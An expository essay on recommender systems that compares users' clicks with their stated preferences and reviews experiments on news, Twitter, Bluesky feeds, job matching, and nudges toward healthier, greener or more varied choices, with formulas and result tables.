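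Recommenders are a harder case for the standard than Mary's employer is, even though a single song or video is hardly transformative. The employer picks one default and keeps it, while a planning recommender can try enormous numbers of sequences on millions of people and keep whichever ones score best. If the company scores sequences by how satisfied users say they are afterward, as critics of click-based ranking often recommend, the score doesn't distinguish sequences that change how users judge from sequences that provide something better. Users' later approval therefore can't prove that the optimization went well if it was also the target.

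A defender of the standard can respond by asking for two judgments, one before and one after. Mushrooms pass both for the man who wanted to like them. The second phase of a moreish visit fails both. Y passes only the second, and cases like that require a further criterion, such as the user's preferences about how she changes. This makes the standard narrower than intended, but it still rules out a good deal.

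### Learning, and the lack of a neutral system

Economists long ago stopped assuming that people have a proper cultural taste of their own, but much of the alarm about recommenders changing tastes depends on that assumption. In a 1988 paper, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy treated appreciation as a kind of capital that people build up through experience, and Knight's model starts from their idea. Di Matteo and Sacco (2026), in *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, study how exposure, social influence, institutions and algorithms together shape musical ecosystems. Before streaming, radio programmers and older siblings also shaped people's tastes, and those tastes were not generally seen as fake.

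No recommender is neutral. A random list reflects the catalogue, so if two thirds of the catalogue is gossip, about two thirds of the list will be too. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, random recommendations shifted users' preferences toward the opposite side of the circle from the one the other recommenders favoured. Freezing users' initial tastes preserves the effects of earlier influences. Ashton and Franklin mention another proposal, to serve people according to the tastes they would have had if they had never used the system, but those tastes would also have been shaped by what they watched and read and by the people they talked to.

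The reply answers the complaint that a recommender changes tastes, if that is the only complaint, but it is a much weaker defence of the planner that picked Y. A friend who teaches someone to enjoy opera can point out what to listen for, and the learner can listen and decide that the friend is wrong. The planner picks Y because it gives a higher total, regardless of whether Y teaches the user to hear more in the music or only makes her easier to predict. In Carroll's simulation, the users' new tastes raised the totals because people who held them chose less at random, which made them easier to predict.

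## Experiments comparing what users click with what they say they want

In the two-self model, the modeller knows exactly what the user's reflective self thinks of each visit, but an experimenter has to ask the user. Several teams have compared users' answers with their clicks, or built recommendations from the answers to see whether users liked them better. The answers and the clicks often favour different items. It is harder to show that the answers are the better guide, partly because most of these experiments also judge the outcome by asking users.

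### Recommending what people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built two recommenders for news articles and tested them against each other. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts that linked to articles. For each one, people rated on a 100-point scale how much they "actually" wanted to read it and how much they would "ideally" want to. They also said how likely they would be to read it now or save it for later. The researchers used the read-now and save-for-later answers about 42 of the articles to train one set of models to predict the "actual" ratings of the other ten, and another set to predict the "ideal" ratings.

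In the main study, 6,488 new people answered the read-now and save-for-later questions about the 42 posts, and each then received one recommendation from the ten remaining articles. The software randomly assigned each person to receive the article that an "actual" model predicted they would most want to read, the one that an "ideal" model predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one of the ten. Both tailored recommendations beat the random one on every measure. The actual and ideal models often picked the same article, so the main comparison uses only the 2,504 people for whom the picks differed. For example, the ideal models were more likely to pick personal finance tips, while the actual models were more likely to pick a story about a paternity scandal.

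| Measure | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

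All rows except the first and last show averages on seven-point scales. The researchers registered eleven predictions before collecting the data, and the data supported ten of them. They also expected people who received the actual-preference article to be more eager to read similar ones in future, but found no difference.

The 52 and 40 per cent are not click rates in the usual sense, because participants had to read an article either way. Anyone who turned down the recommendation was told to expect an article drawn at random from the ten, so a "click" meant preferring the recommendation to a random article. The 40 per cent figure therefore means that six in ten people preferred a random article to the one they supposedly would most like to want. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. This kept the comparison fair, since otherwise the ratings would have come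 only from people who already liked the look of their article. Khambatta and colleagues found that the gains did not differ between people who had chosen their article and people who had not. But on a real service, someone who scrolls past the finance tips gets no benefit from them.

The materials probably favoured the ideal models somewhat. The researchers picked the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them diverged. In the training sample, people for whom the picks differed rated the ideal pick about 15 points higher than the actual pick on ideal wanting (65 against 50), but only about 4 points lower on actual wanting (52 against 57). They therefore gave up little of what they actually wanted by following their ideals. A short-video app has thousands of very tempting items, so following users' ideals there could reduce clicks much more. The predictions were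 also rough, with an average error of about 25 points. Khambatta and colleagues expect a large company's better data to produce larger benefits, which seems reasonable, although better predictions would presumably widen the gap in clicks too.

The study trained both sets of models on survey answers, not browsing history. The "actual" preferences came from asking people, "How much do you actually want to read this?" The study therefore compares two kinds of self-report, with one real choice at the end. A recommender trained on people's behavior, such as what they do late at night, might be further from their ideals than the "actual" models were.

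### Angry posts and agreeable ones

An audit of Twitter came closer to that situation because it used people's own feeds. Smitha Milli of Cornell Tech and five colleagues collected the data in February 2023 and published the results in 2025 as *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The 806 users they recruited installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-based timeline and covered the page so the user could not see them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then answered questions about all twenty or so tweets in random order, including what emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

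The comparison with the chronological feed addresses an old objection to such research, that people see angry posts because they follow angry accounts. It doesn't rule out the possibility that people prefer the angrier tweets from the accounts they follow and the algorithm is just selecting those. Asking users about each tweet was a way to test this.

The audit measured effects in standard deviations (SD) of the answers about the chronological tweets. The algorithm's tweets expressed 0.47 SD more anger than the chronological ones and 0.24 SD more hostility toward the author's political opponents. For political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. After reading the algorithm's selection, users felt 0.17 SD worse about the other political side and 0.08 SD better about their own. They also reported more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness. Milli and colleagues had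 expected them to feel happier and less angry, since platforms test their algorithms partly on whether people return.

Users barely preferred the algorithm's tweets to those in the chronological feed overall (a difference of 0.06 SD), and they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the chronological feed's. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the service with the engagement-based timeline.

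The researchers next simulated a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based one. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents remained about as common. Reading this feed instead of the engagement-based one made no significant difference to how users felt about the two sides.

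That result depends on which tweets were available. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. A three-point score also produces many ties. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained far less hostility toward opponents and did not increase exposure to the user's own side. The improvement came from the researchers' tie-breaking rule, which users had not asked for. A platform that did the same would combine the user's preferences with its own view of what public discussion should look like, whether or not it told users.

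Young adults in another experiment seemed to want more variety. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build a news feed from 15 Facebook posts. The results resembled a ranking by total engagement less than random orderings did. They placed reliable sources near the top and balanced left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as evenly as the engagement ranking did. Kim and colleagues suggest that ranking by stated preference need not produce echo chambers.

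These participants, however, built the feed for an invented person, such as an 18-year-old "Free Thinker" with no party, and explained what values it should follow. One put Fox News and CNN side by side so that the reader would not keep getting one kind of content. The Twitter users were instead asked what they wanted in their own feeds. Someone can sincerely want balance for a young stranger and agreement for themselves, so the two findings may not conflict. The researchers also chose the 15 posts from sources across the political spectrum, which made a balanced feed easy to build.

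### Putting a preference into words

If clicks are a poor guide, a service could let users describe the feed they want. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, already lets people build and share their own feeds. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to write a description of a feed they would like, then try again with help. About half had an interview with a language model, which asked about the feed's purpose, then its topics, then qualities such as tone. The others got written advice covering the same points and wrote a second description on their own. A language model ranked real Bluesky posts according to each description, and participants rated the top twenty posts from their first and second feeds.

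Among people who had the interview, 48 per cent preferred the feed it produced, 29 per cent preferred their original feed and 23 per cent had no preference. Among those who received only written advice, 33 per cent preferred the new feed, 28 per cent preferred the original and 37 per cent had no preference. Interviewed participants liked 56 per cent of the posts in the new feed and disliked 22 per cent, compared with 50 and 28 per cent in the old one. Both feeds were based on stated preferences, so the 48 to 29 result measures how much the interview improved on a first attempt at stating them. The experiment did not test how the interview would compare with an engagement-based feed.

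Some of the improvements came from clarifying what people wanted and had nothing to do with temptation. One participant had asked for live scores, injury reports and trade rumours, and the first feed was mostly about soccer. When the interviewer asked which leagues mattered, the participant, who had forgotten to rule out soccer, named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. Popowski and colleagues call this the articulation gap. When people's clicks differ from what they say they want, they may have described their preferences carelessly, and a service that took their first answer literally would show them things they had meant to exclude.

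People who took the interview also gave lower ratings than people who had only had written advice, even to posts from their original feeds, which they had described before the interview began. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.36 times as great in the written-advice group. Popowski and colleagues think people became more exacting because they had to spell out what they wanted. An interviewer that asks a gaming fan whether the feed should also include scam warnings is challenging a stated preference. This complicates measurement because people's standards have changed by the time they rate the posts.

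Specific requests had drawbacks. Some participants found the interview feed "extremely repetitive", and a Star Wars fan got more Star Wars posts from the original feed. The interviewer had no information about which posts existed, so it could help someone describe a feed that Bluesky did not have enough posts to fill. Each additional request then left less room for what the person wanted most.

How well descriptions predict people's tastes is a separate question. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* examined it in 2023 for users with little or no history, when there were few controlled comparisons. In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) compared written profiles with collaborative filtering, the standard technique, which predicts one person's tastes from the records of people with similar histories. The profiles predicted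 substantially better when histories were short and remained competitive when histories were longer. Combining the two methods worked best. A language model could also, with little loss of accuracy, condense a profile into a small table of readable features that users could check and correct.

So people know a good deal about their own tastes. This modestly supports taking their answers seriously, because descriptions that were mostly wishful thinking would predict badly. But while "I like slow thrillers" describes an existing taste, someone who wishes she felt like reading a novel is describing a taste she lacks, and an accurate predictor would learn to discount her wish. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) keeps these two kinds of information separate. It ranks items using both engagement and requests that users type in ordinary language, so a wish can affect the list even when past behaviour doesn't support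 it.

### Jobs people want and jobs they can get

Unlike a viewer choosing a video, a job seeker can take a job only if the employer agrees. A job recommender therefore has a reason to depart from what people ask for, even when they sincerely want it. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) reports two field experiments run with the French public employment service, in March 2022 and June 2023. The researchers emailed 102,314 job seekers in the first experiment and 150,000 in the second. Of these, 18,947 and 30,973 respectively opened a list of ten vacancies compiled by an algorithm chosen at random from several.

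One algorithm ranked vacancies using what people had told the service when they registered, including their occupation, skills, travel distance and the lowest wage they would accept. Another, a neural network trained on past hires, ranked vacancies by the person's chance of being hired. On average, the vacancy that best matched someone's stated criteria ranked 4,403rd by hiring prospects, and the vacancy with the best prospects ranked 2,027th by stated criteria. The median chance that an application would succeed was about 2 per cent for vacancies on the first algorithm's list and 6 per cent for those on the second's.

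In the 2022 experiment, the list based on stated criteria got the lowest ratings, the fewest clicks (4.2 per cent of vacancies) and the fewest applications (0.45 per cent). A mixed list kept the half of the candidate vacancies with the best hiring prospects and sorted them by stated criteria. It got the highest ratings and the most clicks, raising the click rate by about 15 per cent.

People may still have wanted what they had asked for. The employment service, not the job seeker, set the weights in the formula. Occupation and skills each counted for a third, while the wage counted for less than 7 per cent. People also pass over attractive jobs when they expect a rejection, so their applications reflect their expected chances as well as their preferences. Bied and colleagues analysed the applications from both experiments and found that a better match and a better chance of success each made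 people more likely to apply.

Their model shows how the two should combine. Applying takes effort and rejection is unpleasant, so a person applies only if the job is good enough to justify the risk, and the bar rises as the odds get worse. Let a be the probability that she applies to a vacancy she sees, and p the probability that she gets the job if she does. With a standard assumption about how tastes vary (a logistic distribution), the value to her of seeing the vacancy is proportional to

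value = p × (−ln(1 − a))

The part in brackets combines how likely she is to apply with how much she would gain, on average, from getting a job she had applied for. Three invented vacancies illustrate the consequences.

| Vacancy | Chance she applies | Chance of success | Value × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream job | 40% | 2% | 10.2 |
| Decent job | 20% | 6% | 13.4 |
| Easy job to get | 5% | 10% | 5.1 |

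Ranking by predicted applications would put the dream job first, and ranking only by the odds of success would put the easy one first, but the decent job is worth the most to her. In the French data, people applied to fewer than 1 per cent of the vacancies they saw. At such low rates, the formula is almost the same as p × a, the probability that she both applies and gets the job.

For the 2023 experiment, the researchers built two new algorithms, one that predicted applications and another that predicted hires using the stated criteria and the predicted applications. Both had roughly twice the application rate of the list based on stated criteria. The researchers estimated that the second algorithm's ranking was close to the best possible in value to job seekers. That estimate comes from their own model and uses the scores of the algorithms being evaluated, so it favors those algorithms more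 than an independent measure would.

It is still unknown whether the lists helped anyone find work, because everyone in the experiments got some kind of recommendations and there was no group without them to compare with. There were three recorded hires in the first experiment. In the second, the list based on stated criteria produced about 0.4 hires per thousand recommendations, and most differences between algorithms were too small to distinguish from chance. The model also doesn't account for competition. If the software sends the same promising vacancy to five hundred people, each of them has little chance of getting it.

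Moving the dream job down the list departs from the criteria the job seeker gave, but it serves her wish to be hired, which she presumably also has. Some participants saw star ratings on the first two vacancies for how well each matched their criteria and how likely they were to get it. A job seeker who sees both ratings can decide to try for the dream job anyway, whereas without them the software makes that trade-off for her. The stars did not change the researchers' conclusions about which algorithms worked best, so showing them seems to have done little harm, at least in this setting.

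### Authentic answers and respectable ones

Survey respondents who say they want nature documentaries may mean it, or they may say so because it sounds better. The experiments provide some evidence for both explanations.

Khambatta's training data suggest that people's ideals are rather alike. For actual wanting, each person's predicted favourite scored 6.6 points higher than the most popular article overall. For ideal wanting, the gap was only 3.2 points, although the models were about equally accurate on both. A service could therefore have come fairly close to most people's ideals by recommending the same article to everyone. This similarity could arise because people give socially approved answers, or because most people really would benefit from knowing more about personal finance.

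The same doubt applies to the young adults' feeds. Of the 20 participants, 11 mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as a guiding value and 5 mentioned entertainment. Kim and colleagues had people build feeds for an invented character so that nobody would have to defend their own habits. This removes one reason to give a flattering answer, but asking people to design a good feed for a young stranger also encourages them to be high-minded, and the researchers wanted judgements about what ought to guide a feed. Four participants still produced something like an engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company would, and the other two wanted an educational feed but did not know which sources were reliable.

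Kim and colleagues set a low threshold for identifying a gap between what people engaged with and what they said they wanted. In a one-minute trial, participants reacted to eight posts as they normally would, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with a low-quality post but gave that type of content one coin or none. A person with no preferences who spread the coins as evenly as possible would give one coin to six of the eight posts, so a single stray like could qualify them for the study. The researchers left out people without a gap because they wanted to learn how people explain it, so the interviews provide little evidence of how common it is.

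People did not always give answers that made them look good. Khambatta's participants said they enjoyed the improving article less, which someone trying to impress would have had little reason to admit. The Twitter users wanted fewer attacks on their own side but were content to keep attacks on their opponents, though disliking the other party may be respectable among friends who share one's politics. Milli and colleagues point to a Facebook study by Agan and others in which ranking by stated preference reduced favouritism towards people's own racial or religious group. On Twitter, favouritism towards people's own political side persisted when they were asked what they wanted. One explanation is that people reject racial or religious bias when they think about it but endorse political bias.

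The outcome measures also rely on what users say, so they may share a bias with the stated preferences. A person who says she would ideally read finance tips, and later says that reading them left her better off, may have given the respectable answer both times. Her stated willingness to pay $2.19 a month adds little evidence, because she never had to pay it. Turning the tips down wouldn't prove she was insincere either, since the user in the two-self model sincerely wants to leave the platform but stays anyway.

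Private answers would give a cleaner test of whether people overstate their interest in documentaries to make a good impression. An experimenter could ask half the participants directly whether they want more documentaries, and have the other half toss a coin in secret before answering. Those who get heads say yes regardless, and those who get tails tell the truth, so no single yes reveals what that person wants. If 70 per cent of the coin group say yes, 50 points come from heads and the other 20 come from the half who got tails, which makes the true figure 40 per cent. If 60 per cent of the other group said yes when asked directly, about 20 points of the apparent demand came from people giving the answer they thought would look better.

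Asking users to spend their own money would help to separate insincerity from weakness of will. Suppose the app offers, in the morning, to block gossip from that evening's feed for a dollar. A user who pays and then spends the evening looking for a way around the block sincerely wants to avoid gossip but finds it hard. If a user praises documentaries in the survey but never buys the block, even for a few cents, she probably wants them less than she said. The offer would have to be private, since people may also buy things to look good.

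A longer experiment could give some users a feed built from their stated ideals and others a feed built from their clicks, then let everyone try both after three months and choose one. If most people in both groups chose the ideal feed, that would be good evidence that their original answers were sincere. If each group preferred the feed it already had, the choice would mostly reflect habit or a taste that the feed itself had created.

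## Experiments that nudge users toward healthier, greener or more varied choices

These experiments start with a goal the researchers chose, such as lighter desserts, certified hotels or more news from abroad, rather than with what users say they want. They test whether nudges built into a list of recommendations move people toward that goal.

### How nudges act on a list

Jesse and Jannach sort their 87 nudging mechanisms into four groups. About half change the information that comes with the options, 23 change the arrangement of the options, 8 help people carry out their own plans, and 11 appeal to what other people do or feel. When they published the list, researchers had tested only 18 of the 87 in recommender systems. Six mechanisms matter most for the experiments below.

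Putting an option first works partly because people tend to treat what they see first as more important. A default is the option users get if they do nothing. Salience is how strongly something catches the eye, and a service can raise it with colour, size or a better picture. In a 2015 experiment, Turland and colleagues coloured the safer wireless networks in a phone's list, and people chose them more often. Reordering the list had no significant effect on its own, but combining it with colour had the strongest effect.

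Framing changes how a fact is described without changing the fact. For example, shoppers prefer beef labelled "75% lean" to the same beef labelled "25% fat". A social norm nudge tells the user what other people choose. A decoy is an extra option that the designer expects almost nobody to pick. Suppose a shop recommends a 12-megapixel camera for €200 and a 20-megapixel camera for €300. If it adds an 18-megapixel camera for €320 as a decoy, more shoppers should buy the €300 camera, because it beats the decoy on both price and quality, while the €200 camera beats it only on price. Jesse and Jannach list an experiment on financial products in which decoys changed people's choices and one on snacks in which they did not.

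Position, defaults and decoys can influence users without being noticed, unlike warnings and reminders. Framing and social norms are harder to classify, because a message such as "Nine in ten people liked this" gives users information they could consider carefully but also a reason to stop thinking. As a rough guide, a message that makes people inspect more options has probably made them think, while one that makes the choice feel easier may have let them skip some thinking.

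The research in the catalogue gives a psychological explanation for fewer than a third of the mechanisms, and none of the recommender experiments checked whether participants felt manipulated.

### Ratings that lean toward the prediction

The oldest experiments in this area tested whether showing users a predicted rating changes the rating they give. MovieLens, a film recommendation site at the University of Minnesota, predicts how many stars a user would give each film. In 2003 Dan Cosley and colleagues asked users to re-rate films while showing them predictions, some of which the researchers had raised or lowered. The new ratings moved toward the displayed prediction, whether or not it was accurate. However, users could detect systems that manipulated their predictions.

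In laboratory experiments published in 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues found that invented predictions moved people's ratings toward them even when people rated television shows and jokes right after seeing them. This suggests that the effect is not only due to people forgetting how much they liked something. The shift grew in proportion to the size of the distortion and depended on how reliable people thought the system was.

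Psychologists call this anchoring. A simple way to write it is

reported rating = (1 − a) × own opinion + a × displayed prediction

where a is the strength of the pull. If a is 0.3, a viewer who thinks a film deserves 3 stars and sees a prediction of 4 will report 3.3. The system then records an error of 0.7 stars when its real error was 1.0, so it looks more accurate than it is. It also learns that she likes such films slightly more than she does. A service can avoid both problems by hiding its prediction until the user has rated the film.

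When recommendations anchor people's ratings, they may change only what people report. Adomavicius's group found in 2018 that random recommendations also changed how much people were willing to pay for songs, which is harder to explain as a reporting error. Köcher and colleagues (2019), whose work Jesse and Jannach discuss, found that when they recommended a particularly large backpack, people did not choose it more often but chose larger backpacks on average. A company that counted only sales of the recommended item would have missed this effect.

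### Recipes

Jesse and Jannach (2021), in *Explorations in Digital Nudging for Online Food Choices*, tested five nudges on 225 paid online participants across two studies. Each participant picked three of five food categories and then chose one of six popular recipes in each. A control group saw plain lists. The other participants saw lists with one vegetarian dish highlighted in colour, one pasta dish preselected, one fish dish labelled "90% of people liked this", and one sandwich both preselected and labelled with the same message.

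Across these four categories, people chose the nudged recipe about 36 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent in the control group. When the nudges were analysed separately, only the combined one had a statistically significant effect, more than doubling the chance that someone chose the sandwich. The researchers then tried the combined nudge in every category with 50 new participants, who chose the nudged recipe about 58 per cent of the time.

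The nudged recipe was always second on the list, whether or not it was healthy. The results therefore show that a site can steer people toward a dish, and it could use the same method to promote whichever dish earns it the most money.

Only the dessert choices involved health. All the desserts were high in calories or contained alcohol, and after a participant chose one, a warning about the calories or alcohol appeared. In 20 of 45 cases the participant changed the choice, and 15 of those 20 ended with a dessert that had fewer calories or no alcohol. In the second group, about 37 per cent changed their choice. No group saw a neutral "Are you sure?", so some of the 20 might have changed their minds after any interruption.

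People did not choose the pasta dish significantly more often when it was preselected than when it appeared in the plain list, although an earlier experiment on snacks had found defaults very effective. Jesse and Jannach suspect that the earlier page made the alternatives harder to reach, because people had to press buttons to see all the options. If so, some of the default's apparent effect came from the extra effort of choosing something else.

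### Coffee and hotels

People often buy the less green product even when they know which one is greener. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) tested whether the wording of a recommendation could change that in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*. Their 529 participants chose from either a set of instant coffees or a set of hotels in Vienna. Each person first stated some preferences, such as a dark roast or a pool, and then saw four items that matched their most important preferences equally well. Two of the four had a green attribute, which was a packaging claim for coffee and an environmental certificate for hotels.

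A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a two-sentence explanation for every item. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions, which differed in what the model wrote about the greener items.

| Explanation of a greener item | Chose a greener item | Difficulty of choosing (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches your preferences | 51% | 3.60 |
| The same, and has recycled packaging | 54% | 3.39 |
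| The same, and choosing it helps reduce landfill waste | 69% | 2.76 |
| The same, and similar customers chose it for its packaging | 67% | 3.20 |

The plain statement in the second row is the clearest challenge of the three. People rated explanations that included it as more useful than those without it, but their choices barely changed. A company that relied on these ratings would have thought the statement was changing what people chose.

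The framed and social versions raised green choices by 18 and 16 percentage points over the first row. With about 130 people per group, the true effect of framing could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 30 points. Halimeh and colleagues describe this kind of nudge as an invitation to reflect more deliberately, but their results suggest otherwise. Both versions made the choice feel easier, and they conclude that the wording gave people a shortcut for settling a close decision. A shortcut helps someone torn between two equally good coffees, but it doesn't give them a reason to choose one.

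The social version has a further problem, which is that the model had no evidence of what other customers did. The researchers checked the explanations with a second language model and human readers, and found that more than 99 per cent of the environmental claims followed from the item's listed attribute. But they instructed the first model to report what similar customers "actually did" while giving it only the user's preferences and the item's attributes, with no purchase records. On a real site the resulting sentence would be an invented statistic, and a false reason can't turn a nudge into a challenge, even if the site displays it openly.

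The setting also favoured the nudges. Participants saw no prices, ratings or real brands and did not have to buy anything. The sentence about the planet would have been less persuasive if the certified hotel had cost €30 more. All four items suited participants equally, so they gave up nothing by choosing a greener one, which probably explains why satisfaction stayed between 5.78 and 5.93 out of 7 in every group. All three green versions also came with a badge, which the researchers added because text alone had much weaker effects in a pilot. The badge can't explain the differences among those three versions, but it may have contributed to their lead over the first row.

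A shop could also leave the explanations unchanged and rank greener products higher. In *Trading Engagement for Sustainability*, Vestrum, Bergh and Syrdal (2026) rank Amazon products with a weighted score like that of the video app that balanced clicks against stated value, but they replace stated value with a penalty for the product's estimated carbon footprint. They found that re-ranking could substantially cut the footprint of recommended items with little loss of predicted engagement.

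They tested this on old review data, so nobody saw the new lists. The footprints are also rough, because the method extrapolates from 866 products with proper assessments to a catalogue of about 72,000. They argue that a single visible weight is more transparent than a preference built into a model through training, which is true for an auditor who can see the weight. Shoppers see only the order of the list, as on the recipe site that moves healthier dishes to the top without telling users.

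### Books from other genres

The green choices did not affect satisfaction, but nudges can change what people choose and leave them slightly less satisfied with it. As a warning, Halimeh and colleagues cite an experiment from early 2022 with 1,064 users of a Brazilian book recommendation site. The users named their favourite genres and then saw 24 books in a phone app, alternating between genres they had and had not chosen. About half also saw a social cue on every book from an unchosen genre, such as "90% liked this book", "Netflix will adapt this book" or "Recommended by Stephen King". All users could add any number of books to a reading list.

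About 30 per cent of the books people added in the plain app came from genres they had not chosen, compared with about 36 per cent in the app with cues. Readers who saw the cues also opened 30 per cent more book descriptions, including those for books in their favourite genres, and took about five and a half minutes to choose instead of a little over four. By the rough test above, the cues made people consider their options more carefully, the opposite of the coffee result. The extra time could also mean that the cues drew readers to books they then found irrelevant.

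Afterwards, 762 readers filled in a questionnaire. Those who had seen the cues were less satisfied with the app and the books on their lists, and less inclined to use the app again or read the books they had just chosen. They also found it less clear why the app had recommended those books. The differences were all under 5 per cent, and average satisfaction stayed above 4 out of 5. Both groups had picked from the same kind of list, so the cues had made people choose more adventurously and feel a bit worse about it. Roughly 100 people who had seen the cues left written comments, and none of them mentioned the cues.

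The cues probably lowered satisfaction because they led readers to choose books for reasons that had little to do with their own tastes. A reader who loves romance might add a work of non-fiction because Bill Gates recommends it, then feel less sure she will ever open it. The number in one cue, "Favorited 36 times today", was invented. The cues were also unusually frequent, appearing on every second book. A service that used them occasionally might encourage some exploration without lowering satisfaction, though the experiment did not test this.

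### What varied news is for

People don't agree on what makes a news feed better the way they more or less agree on what makes a dessert lighter, and "more diverse" does not settle the question. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) takes three traditional views of what a democracy needs from its citizens and derives a different recommender from each.

On the liberal view, citizens choose freely what to read and need enough information to vote. On the participatory view, they should take an active part in public life, which requires a fair picture of all significant groups in society. On the deliberative view, they should test their opinions against other people's.

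| Democratic aim | What the recommender should do | For a reader who opens only celebrity news |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Follow the reader's interests and let her adjust the settings | Leave her alone, if the choice is really hers |
| Participatory | Represent all significant groups and encourage people to get involved | Nudge her to try some political news |
| Deliberative | Show each reader views she has not met | Find out what she believes and offer a good argument against it |

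The same feed can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another. Helberger points out that a bubble of like-minded articles might help an expert deepen their expertise, which suits the liberal aim, or give a marginalised group the confidence to speak up, which suits the participatory one. Either bubble fails by the deliberative standard. The right tone also depends on the aim, since an angry, activist article may get people to a meeting, while a calm one is better for tolerance.

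A service that challenges someone's news habits should state its purpose. If a label says only that an article will "broaden your perspective", readers can't tell whether the service is trying to inform their vote, recruit them or change their minds, so they can't judge its reason. Without a stated purpose, researchers can count how many different articles people see, but they can't determine whether the difference was worthwhile. Helberger adds that a service that steers readers toward the common good should explain its editorial logic to the public so that people can hold it responsible.

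### Experiments with news readers

Modre, Neidhardt and Nalis adopt the deliberative aim in *Value-Based Nudging in News Recommender Systems*. In their 2023 experiment, 117 people saw four articles from the Austrian weekly *Der Falter* on each of three subjects (climate, migration and veganism) and picked one per subject to read. Three of the articles in each set were similar in features such as tone and viewpoint. The remaining article, the target, always appeared third.

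| What accompanied the target article | People | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38 | 10 of 114 | 8.8% |
| Feedback on the reader's past reading | 48 | 21 of 144 | 14.6% |
| A message that varied reading is the norm | 31 | 22 of 93 | 23.7% |

Only the social norm had a statistically significant effect. It nearly tripled the target article's share of choices, but picking at random among four articles would give 25 per cent, so the nudge lifted an unpopular article to about average. The feedback had little chance to work, since the researchers did not know what anyone had read and gave everyone feedback on hypothetical habits. The analysis also treats each person's three choices as if they came from three different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The researchers recruited participants from their own networks and those recruits' contacts,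 and all the articles came from a newspaper with a clear editorial line.

In a preregistered experiment, *Nudging News Readers*, Mattis, Groot Kormelink and colleagues tested whether popularity cues and social norm messages would interest people in current affairs, and found no significant effect from any of them. Moving the articles to a better position had a strong effect. In 2025, Mattis, Heitz and colleagues reported the same pattern outside the laboratory in *Nudges for News Recommenders*, a seven-day experiment with a news app in the United Kingdom. Environmental articles in a prominent, highlighted position attracted more readers, who spent longer on them and remembered more. Automatically simplifying the text made no significant difference. Neither treatment reduced satisfaction.

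Messages that named a value or a reason had mixed results, while changing an article's position without giving a reason worked well. This is a problem for anyone who would rather challenge readers than override them. The recall result makes it slightly less of one, because people who remember an article have presumably taken it in, so an article they chose because of its position can still lead to some thought afterwards. Position can also reinforce readers' existing views. In *Understanding How News Recommender Systems Influence Selective Exposure*, large articles at the top of a page attracted more readers when they agreed with the reader's views.

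Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026) combined a change in story selection with a change in wording in *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*. For five weeks in 2025, they sent 120 American readers a daily newsletter of ten Associated Press stories. The comparison version matched each reader's past interests, so someone who had clicked on 80 sports stories and 20 political ones got mostly sports. The new version also tried to match the share of domestic and world news to what the agency had published that day.

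To do this, the software fills the newsletter one story at a time and subtracts a penalty for imbalance from each candidate's predicted appeal. The penalty is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of proportions:

penalty = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of each kind of news in the day's supply and q is its share in the newsletter. If half the day's news is domestic and half is foreign, a newsletter with nine domestic stories and one foreign story has a penalty of 0.51. With seven domestic stories and three foreign ones, the penalty falls to 0.09, and with five of each it is zero. The penalty is therefore small for a mildly uneven newsletter and rises steeply as the newsletter becomes more lopsided.

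The balanced newsletters showed readers a wider mix of news, which was almost guaranteed by their design, and led them to read a wider mix. The second result is more interesting but, as with the gossip clips, it could have occurred without any change in taste. The baseline is also an editorial decision. Because the newsletters matched the Associated Press's output, the agency's choice of how much foreign news to publish determined what counted as balance.

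Sun and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the previews of stories that the balancing had added, to link them to the reader's interests. Previews that connected a story to an article the reader had read did better than both the originals and previews that appealed to a general topic. The general appeals could be strained. For a reader interested in technology, the model turned a story about bright auroras on Jupiter into one about advances in space imaging. In a pilot, it linked the death of Virginia Giuffre to a change of leadership at 7-Eleven, presenting both as stories of "determination". The researchers then tightened the rule for when the model could draw a connection.

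### When the nudge stops

All of these experiments measured choices while the nudge was in place, and none used a fixed set of options to test whether tastes had changed. The recipe, coffee and book experiments each lasted one session. Sun and colleagues suggest that five weeks of balanced newsletters may have led readers to value a balance of domestic and foreign news. That is possible, but readers may also have come to expect the format because it arrived every morning.

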